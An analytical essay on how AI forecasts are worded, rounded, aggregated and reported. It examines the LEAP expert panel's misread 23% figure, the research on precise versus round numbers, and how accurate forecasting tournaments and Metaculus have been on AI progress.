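Complaints about false precision often concern forecasters who write 23% instead of 20%, and there is better evidence that this kind of precision gives a number unearned authority. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested how people react to exact figures in two experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that volunteers in the first judged people who had answered geography questions with figures like 20.85 miles to be more confident than people who had answered with figures like 21 miles. In the second, which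 InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* also covered, 163 people guessed the prices of goods using suggestions from an audience. When they chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, they preferred those who gave figures like $63 to those who gave figures like $60.

That preference has some basis. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision helped predict accuracy beyond what people's stated confidence could. Someone who puts a distance at 2,611 miles has probably looked it up. But nobody can look up the probability of a war, and in the rounding test, avoiding round percentages did not indicate skill. If readers judge percentages the way they judge distances and prices, they will credit some forecasters with knowledge they don't have.

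Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that precise wording influences people because listeners in a conversation normally assume that a speaker gives as much detail as is justified and useful. They report that this influence disappears when people have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. False precision in an AI report should therefore mislead mainly people who already trust its publisher.

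Too many digits can also put readers off. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, people found risk estimates with more decimal places less believable, and the risks seemed smaller to them. Round numbers are easier to process, and *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* cites research suggesting that people like them better for that reason. A review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, similarly concludes from the congruence principle that communicators lose credibility when they make an exact prediction about something nobody can calculate. Readers would probably ridicule a forecast of a 14.37% chance of an AI catastrophe, but they might assume that a figure of 14% had been calculated.

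Confidence can also backfire once people see how accurate an adviser has been, according to the same review. This works for weather forecasts because people see the result the next day. Readers of a forecast about 2035 must wait years for that feedback, so they have little to judge it by except how confident and expert the forecaster seems. *Do People Listen to Cassandra? (2025)* examines persuasion and accuracy together in geopolitical forecasts. It starts from the premise that superforecasters and averaging can make forecasts more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't make them useful.

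### Adding a range

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found that people took a forecast more seriously when it gave a range around the number. Publishers can admit uncertainty this way, though they may fear that readers will take the forecast less seriously. In 12 experiments, 17,615 people predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser, sometimes with a confidence interval. In the COVID-19 experiment, for example, a model might predict 146,000 US deaths by August 1, 2020, and some participants also learned that there was a 95% chance of a total between 140,000 and 158,000.

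In most of the experiments, participants could replace their own prediction with the adviser's, and they did so about 3 percentage points more often when the adviser's prediction included an interval. The effect was in that direction in 11 of the 12 experiments and was statistically significant in seven. Forecasters therefore do not necessarily lose influence by giving a range.

Intervals also made people more likely to follow bad advice. In one baseball experiment, some participants received good predictions and others received randomly altered ones, and the interval's effect did not differ between the two groups. The stated level of confidence made no difference either. People followed advice 34.8% of the time when it had no interval, 40.6% when it had a 75% interval, and 40.8% when it had a 95% interval. They seem to have responded to the presence of an interval, regardless of what it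 contained. An AI report could gain unearned authority in the same way, by adding a range that nobody has checked.

These intervals were around quantities, such as deaths or points scored. The closest equivalent in AI forecasting is a range of dates for a milestone. The experiments didn't test how readers respond to a range around a probability, such as Sempere's 5% to 25%.

Admitting uncertainty can also reduce trust a little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports an experiment in several countries in which people rated a statistic as less trustworthy when told it was uncertain. Ratings fell by 0.15 points when the uncertainty was expressed in numbers and by 0.26 points when it was expressed in words, so publishers who admit uncertainty seem to lose less trust by using numbers.

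### Slanting a message with words

Words make it easier to mislead than numbers do, though they may sound more modest. In an experiment in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), 251 senders saw a bar showing what share of the balls in a box were red. Each wrote a numerical message about the chance of drawing a red ball ("66 percent") and a verbal one ("it is probable"), then chose which they would rather send to a receiver, who had to guess the true chance. Senders chose words 14% of the time when they earned more if the receiver's guesses were accurate, 35% when they earned more for high guesses, and 40% when they earned more for low ones.

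Most senders were unwilling to lie with a number. Even when they were paid for high guesses, the median numerical message matched the truth, although about a tenth of the messages overstated the chance by 52 points or more. But senders who were paid for high guesses and preferred a verbal message overstated the chance by a median of 15 points, judging by the percentages they later assigned to their words. A word like "probable" covers many values, so they could tell themselves it was true.

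The slanting moved receivers' guesses about 15 points in the direction that paid the sender, and telling receivers about the sender's incentives did little to protect them. Thaler and colleagues saw a similar pattern when another 249 senders chose between exact numbers and ten-point ranges. When senders had a reason to persuade, the share who chose ranges rose from 22% to just over half.

In a second experiment, academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. A University of Warwick briefing on the study reports that the researchers chose words rather than numbers 12.5% of the time when they aimed for accuracy and 41% when they aimed to persuade. Policymakers predicted effects 22% larger when they were paired with a researcher who had a reason to exaggerate. The briefing suggests giving words and numbers together, so that readers get both the explanation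 and the size of the effect.

Verbal probabilities can cause problems even when nobody is trying to persuade. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) concluded in *Words or Numbers?* that the ambiguity of verbal phrases interferes with people's decisions, beyond any errors in translating the phrases into percentages. They advise firms to use numerical probabilities where possible.

But the senders' honesty with numbers may not carry over to AI forecasts. The senders knew the correct figure, so giving a false one was plainly a lie, whereas nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035. A forecaster who wavers between 10% and 30% can publish whichever figure suits their cause without lying, and the number will look just as exact.

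### The effect on forecasters

Friedman and colleagues also tested how numbers affect the people who produce them. They asked 208 officials and 1,561 people online to judge 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants, chosen at random, gave percentages, and the rest chose from seven terms running from "remote" to "almost certain". To score both groups on the same scale, the experimenters sorted the percentages into the seven ranges covered by the terms. They then replaced every answer in both groups with the average percentage for its range on that question.

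People who used numbers were less accurate than those who used words, with Brier scores 14% worse among officials and 11% worse online. They also gave more extreme answers. Officials' percentages averaged 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for words. Friedman and colleagues suggest that people who are nearly sure start at 100% and come down only to 90% or 95%. If they must pick a word, they may choose "very likely", which in official usage can mean as little as 80%.

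The weakest participants accounted for most of the gap. Without the worst-scoring quarter, it shrank to 5% for officials and 3% for online participants. Among people who scored better than the median, it was no longer statistically significant.

Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. The experiment's scale defined "remote" as 0% to 14%, but many people use that word only for very small chances. Someone who meant 5% might have chosen "very unlikely" and been scored as more cautious than they were. When the experimenters used the terms' usual meanings instead, the gap fell to 6% for officials and 4% online, though it remained significant.

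Friedman's later study of officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives less reason to blame numbers. He found that officials were overconfident whether they used words or numbers, and concluded that the choice made no meaningful difference. His results for high probabilities support that conclusion, since statements rated at 95% were false 38% of the time, close to the 32% for "almost certain". For low probabilities, officials seem to have done better with words. Statements with a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, compared with 32% for statements rated at 10%. Officials may simply have saved "remote" for the least plausible statements. Still, the difference matters for AI forecasts because many estimates of catastrophic risk are low percentages.

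The officials' overconfidence was much larger than any effect of format. In surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023, 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Friedman calculated that 96% would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain. Even when they chose 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident about future events, although those questions may have been harder.

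The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whichever statement they were asked about. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. A survey that asks only for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe could have the same bias.

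The two-minute briefing that improved officials' scores showed them a graph of earlier participants' overconfidence and explained that almost everyone would have done better by being less certain. The 689 officials who read it gave answers averaging 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the 643 who did not. The briefing reduced overconfidence, but even the officials who read it scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Friedman surveyed each person only once, so we don't know whether the benefit lasts. The same advice would worsen the forecasts of people who are already too cautious, such as the Canadian intelligence analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study.

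People can learn to use numbers without becoming badly overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* covers thousands of forecasters over three years, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. However, the tournament's organizers had designed the questions and the forecasters' interactions to improve accuracy. People who write AI reports and have never received scores on their earlier forecasts may be more overconfident.

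The evidence that numbers create false authority is therefore stronger for authors than for readers. Numbers led people to make more extreme probability judgments, though the effect was modest and came mostly from weak forecasters. The experiment that directly tested whether numbers make readers more willing to act did not support the idea. An exact figure from a trusted source can suggest more knowledge to readers than a round one, but the evidence for this comes from distances and prices, not from probabilities such as 20% and 23%. Experimenters could test whether it applies to AI forecasts by giving policy staff the same forecast as "unlikely", "20%" or "23%", with and without the reasoning behind it, and measuring how far each version moved their own estimates.

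## Does the number answer the question that readers think it answers?

Rounding cannot fix a forecast that is reported as the answer to a question the survey didn't ask. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose 339 experts answer monthly questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" progress scenario. The average was correct, but the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario in December 2030, when the institute plans to ask them which of three scenarios fits best.

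In the rapid scenario, AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finish years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any freelance software engineer. In the slow scenario, it can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher with occasional help. A moderate scenario lies in between. All three describe what AI can do at reasonable cost, and panelists had to ignore whether regulation or habit keeps people from using it. The 23% is therefore not a forecast of how much AI will have changed the economy by 2030.

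### Three questions about one scenario

Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. Most readers want to know that number. Now suppose a survey asks the same expert for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The expert thinks there is a 90% chance the panel will pick it if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. That gives a 21% chance that the panel picks "rapid" correctly (0.23 × 0.90) and a 15% chance that it does so wrongly (0.77 × 0.20), so the expert should answer 36%.

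An expert who thought the panel would be wrong 10% of the time in either direction should answer 28%. A reader who took 23% as the answer to this question would infer that the expert's belief was only 4% under the first set of assumptions and 16% under the second.

A predicted vote share is a third quantity. Suppose the expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 85% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will if it does not. The likeliest vote share is 20%, but the average over both futures is 35% (0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20). Under squared error, which the institute uses for this question, the best answer is the average. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%. Neither answer matches the expert's belief of 23%, and few panelists can have worked this out during a survey that took a median of 44 minutes.

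Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that vote shares also don't show how sure people are. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

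Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree, so the share will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who sees a 49% chance of an eruption might answer 0%, the more likely outcome. But under squared-error scoring, the best answer is 49%, the average of a 49% chance that everyone says yes and a 51% chance that nobody does. So a forecast of a vote share can be read as a probability if the experts will agree about what happened and the forecasters report averages.

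Experts will probably not agree that closely about AI scenarios. The survey warned that reasonable people might disagree about them, and people already did in 2025. Bouchard read the slow scenario as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Murphy and colleagues summarized it as a plateau close to current abilities, and some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario's level. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate could therefore still expect 15% of colleagues to choose "rapid", and would be correct to answer 15%.

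### The defense and the correction

The LEAP report described its question in several ways. The main text presented the answer as the chance that the world would match the scenario, while a footnote called it the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. Only the appendix had the exact wording, which asked for a percentage of panelists.

A co-author of the report, replying to Bouchard, agreed that the results should describe each scenario as only the "best matching" of three. The co-author defended presenting the results as probabilities because the panel's later judgment would settle the question. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario came true, and the institute wanted a question it could score, so it rewarded forecasters for predicting their peers. Ezra Karger, another co-author, added that this separates the panel's view from any one member's. A panelist who will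 call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the others will say.

These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. An answer of 50% could come from an expert who sees an even chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to be unanimous either way. It could also come from an expert who expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens. Survey designers could distinguish the two by also asking for each expert's own probability of rapid progress, even though nobody could score it.

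By early December the institute had changed the text, after a blogger called titotal took up the argument. Bouchard quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the results, because the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That seems right. The scenario question was one of 18, and the finding it supported, that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, also rested on forecasts about jobs and mathematics. But it was also the question closest to what most readers want to know, and changing the report's text could not correct the answers already collected. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different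 questions in unknown proportions.

News coverage simplified the number further. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented it as the odds that experts gave "the tech leaders' timeline of rapid progress". Murphy and colleagues had said only that the scenario matched some of those leaders' claims.

A later survey asked a clearer question, but its summary left out part of it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists and several other groups for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030. They told respondents to allow for uncertainty about AI's abilities and for disagreement among the experts. The economists' average for "rapid" was 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, reported that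 economists "assign a 14% chance to an exceptionally rapid-progress scenario materializing", without mentioning the panel. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* repeated the 14% as the economists' probability of rapid progress. If the economists expected the panel to choose "rapid" 10% of the time when progress was not rapid, and to fail to choose it 10% of the time when it was, their 14% would imply only a 5% probability of rapid progress itself.

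The drop from 23% to 14% also doesn't show that experts had grown more skeptical. The respondents were different, and a scenario's expected vote share is different from its chance of coming first. If a steady fifth of experts will favor a scenario, its expected vote share is 20%, but it has almost no chance of coming first.

### How format and wording move answers

The way a survey collects answers can matter far more than how many digits it reports. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey on existential risk by the same institute, in which respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

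Both formats can bias answers. People who think extinction very unlikely may still choose a percentage much higher than they believe, because the smallest whole percentage above zero, 1%, is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million. Examples like lightning strikes may pull answers down towards the odds of rare accidents. With such a large gap between the two medians, the survey can't show which is closer to what people believed, and debating whether the 5% should have been 4% would be pointless.

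The LEAP author who replied to Bouchard saw this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from the effects of wording. The distinction is useful, because nobody should expect a change of format to move a 23% answer by a factor of thousands. But wording can also greatly change more ordinary forecasts. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked some of them when machines would be able to do all human tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations. According to Bouchard, the median dates were 69 years apart. If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the dates should be close. The LEAP author replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two questions mean the same thing. Either way, a reader who sees only "experts' median date for human-level AI" can't tell which question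 the experts answered.

Bouchard originally complained that LEAP's slowest scenario already included a lot of progress, so respondents might treat that much as the minimum. The reply was that "best matching" also covers slower futures, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Asking only one version of the question can't settle this, but the institute could randomly give half the panel an extra scenario in which AI stagnates and see whether the share for "rapid" falls.

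Background information given to survey respondents can create a similar mismatch. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. But respondents had been given a starting level of 2%, a figure from an earlier version of the same study. The published figures therefore imply roughly fourfold growth, although the median expert had predicted a ninefold increase from the 2% baseline.

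### Decimals that nobody stated

If ten experts answer 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 50%, their average is 23%, even though every answer is a multiple of five. If the last expert had said 60%, the average would have been 24%. An average like this is not evidence that anyone can tell a 23% chance from a 20% chance.

The number can still be a good measurement of average opinion. In LEAP, the middle half of answers to the scenario question ran from 10% to 30%. With that much spread and about 340 respondents, the standard error of the average is a little under one percentage point, so a similar sample of experts would probably have averaged between 21% and 25%. That is precise enough to justify reporting whole percentages but not tenths. Even so, Karger and colleagues told their respondents that an earlier panel had expected 29.8% of panelists to choose "slow", 47.9% "moderate"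 and 22.3% "rapid". They also give the economists' median for "slow" as 39.9% in one table and 38.3% in another, perhaps because they weighted or filtered the answers differently.

The choice of statistic often matters more than the rounding. LEAP's average was 23% and its median 20%, while the economists' average was 14% and their median 10%. Murphy and colleagues used averages because each person's three answers add up to 100%, and averages preserve that total while medians may not. In the later survey, the medians for economists and AI experts combined were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to 90%. That is a sound reason to publish the average, but readers also need the median because it is closer to what a typical respondent said.

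Some of LEAP's percentages are shares of respondents, like those in the Council on Foreign Relations survey. The report's second 23% is the share of experts whose median forecast was that AI would score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Some experts gave the round answer of exactly 90%, so even this share depended on whether to include them. Murphy and colleagues calculated it both ways and averaged the two results, so the 23% isn't the share of experts who gave any particular answer.

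### Loose terms and missing conditions

Forecasts of "AGI" show how much can depend on a definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's survey from April and May 2026, gives two definitions of it. The main text requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead requires a system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. An AI that was better than nine lawyers in ten but worse than the best one could meet the first standard and fail the second. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used "AGI" for a system with all of humans' cognitive capabilities,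 so his forecast of five to ten years isn't directly comparable with forecasts that use either definition.

The same summary has a heading about a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That year assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rising to 50% in the late 2050s, judging by the experts' later dates. Combining medians this way is approximate, but leaving out the condition makes AGI look several years closer than the experts' answers imply.

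A few words can decide how a policy question resolves. In LEAP's next survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. If the question had been whether a major government would restrict access to an advanced AI model, the answer would have become "yes" within days.

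That question had resolution criteria clear enough to exclude the order, but a forecast about a "major AI law" might not. A forecaster could see a 90% chance that Congress passes some provision on AI by 2028, perhaps inside a defense bill, and a 15% chance that it requires licenses for advanced models. If a survey doesn't specify which would count, some respondents will estimate the first probability and others the second, and the average won't be an estimate of either.

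### Writing down what the number measures

Before using a published forecast, a reader can write down the exact question, who answered it, when they answered, and which summary statistic turned their answers into one number. Four of the forecasts above look like this:

| As a reader might repeat it | Question asked | Respondents and date | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid" as the best match in December 2030? | LEAP experts, summer 2025 | Mean (median 20%) |
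| 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | What is the chance that "rapid" will be an expert panel's most common choice at the end of 2030? | 69 economists, October 2025 to February 2026 | Mean (median 10%) |
| AGI by 2050 | If most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will that happen? | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Median |
| 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model by 2030 | When will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds? | LEAP experts, May to June 2026 | Median |

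The reader can then rewrite each claim using only the information in its row. The first claim becomes "In summer 2025, experts expected on average that 23% of a panel would call AI progress rapid in December 2030." If the rewritten claim no longer supports the argument it was used for, that argument needs different evidence.

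## How accurate have forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI been?

From June to October 2022, three years before it launched LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four of the outcomes.

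| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The decimal in the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast made almost no difference. The forecast's logarithmic penalty was 3.77, and rounding to 2% would have raised the penalty to 3.91. A forecast of 10% would have cut it to 2.30, so the superforecasters' problem was that they were far too confident.

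If the four outcomes had been independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one big surprise than four separate ones. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields.

Forecasters had made the same mistake in a contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated AI performance on tests such as MATH. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind missed by the widest margins, and their predictions were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt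 himself were the best calibrated.

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but were much too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that forecasters don't underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every technology forecast would therefore have improved the AI forecasts while making those for carbon capture even worse.

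### Individuals, medians and simple rivals

The tournament's individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple baselines do well on both. But "no change" must have done very badly on the AI tests, where scores rose fast.

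Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating trends. A report that quotes one expert's percentage is therefore using a less reliable kind of forecast than a group's median.

Expertise helped to some extent. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. But participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100.

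### A survey about 2025

AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey at the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

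| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
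| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a final score of 66.3%. It later corrected that score to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

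"No change" would have done much worse than the forecasters on most of these tests. On OSWorld it would have missed by 48 points. SWE-Bench Verified is an exception, because the median forecast missed by 7 points and "no change" would have missed by only 9. (The starting score there comes from OpenAI's o3 model, and some early respondents had seen an older figure of 55%.)

On public concern, a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1.4. Epoch AI suspects that many people expected a small increase and picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought.

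The revenue forecast was low partly because the survey's starting figure was outdated. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the actual total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which few people expected. One participant, who reviewed their own answers for Planned Obsolescence, had also been much too low on revenue and somewhat too high on the test scores.

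### Three percentages and what they prove

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median forecast of 40% but was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

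Epoch AI counted the 60% and 65% as correct and the 30% as an underestimate, but a Brier score uses more of the information in the numbers:

(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.2575

That score is slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but it is almost no evidence of poor forecasting. If the weapons rating had stayed at medium, the score would have been 0.12, so one decision at one company more than doubled it. Even if the three stated probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, there would have been about a 12% chance of all three happening. The events weren't really independent either, since better coding skills could raise both the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings.

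These questions were also partly about OpenAI's behavior. Some respondents thought the company had a reason to understate the dangers of its models. They could expect a model to be dangerous and still give a low probability that OpenAI would say so. The same gap between what respondents believe and what they answer complicated the interpretation of LEAP's 23%.

### Was Metaculus near chance?

Metaculus has a longer record, and critics and staff have disagreed about its accuracy. An earlier analysis described the platform's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI as "near chance", with a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this score came from a small subset of its questions. It found that the crowd's median forecast scored 0.207 across 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, which had drawn 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people. A second version of the crowd forecast, which gives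 more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

Metaculus pointed out that someone who picked percentages at random would average a Brier score of 0.33. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. Metaculus staff also simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

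These arguments show that a score of 0.207 is compatible with skilled forecasting, but not how much skill there was. For forecasts around 25% or 75%, the standard deviation of the score on a single question is about 0.2, so the average over 64 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.025. The crowd beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.043, which is less than two standard errors.

Always forecasting 50% is also a weak baseline. If 29% of the questions had resolved "yes", giving every question a 29% chance would have scored 0.206, about the same as the crowd. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a person who expected most proposed events not to happen might have come close. Metaculus did not compare its forecasts with such a base rate, which would be more useful than the disputed comparison with chance.

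The evidence is stronger for the 88 settled questions that asked for a quantity or a date. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the result be x or less?" The crowd scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored a worse 0.172. When Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could change the crowd's score, the score was almost never that bad. But this baseline is also easy to beat, because someone who knows a test's current score and recent trend would never spread the probability evenly.

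The weighted version scored 0.103 here, slightly worse than the plain median. A staff member explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions it missed most badly, and that moving its forecasts further towards the extremes made this worse. The adjustment had helped with yes-or-no questions about AI, but it did not help with quantities.

Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open, including the last days, when the outcome may be obvious. Its score of 0.207 is therefore not comparable with the AI Digest survey's 0.26, which comes from forecasts that people made about a year ahead and could not revise.

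### LEAP and the Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

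AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had settled the problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two organizations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

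Murphy and colleagues included only the 60% forecast for 2040 in their report's summary, so a reader now may think the experts correctly considered the proofs more likely than not. The forecasts for nearer dates show how much earlier the proofs came than the experts expected. At a steady rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2027 implies only about a 5% chance by September 2026.

The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were within about a percentage point of those implied by a simple base rate that ignores AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year. From September 2025, that rate implies a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040, whether or not AI is involved.

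Forecasts varied widely around the median. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within "a year or year and a half". One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, but a rival company solved one first.

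### Has the Millennium question resolved?

The experts may still get a good score for 2027, because LEAP's question requires more than an AI finding a proof. It resolves "yes" only after the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. If it is unclear how much the AI contributed, a majority of five specialists must agree that its contribution was original, important and probably necessary for the solution.

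The Clay Institute has called the Riemann proof historic but is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). LEAP's criteria don't require anyone to receive the prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could treat a statement by Clay as enough or wait for full acceptance.

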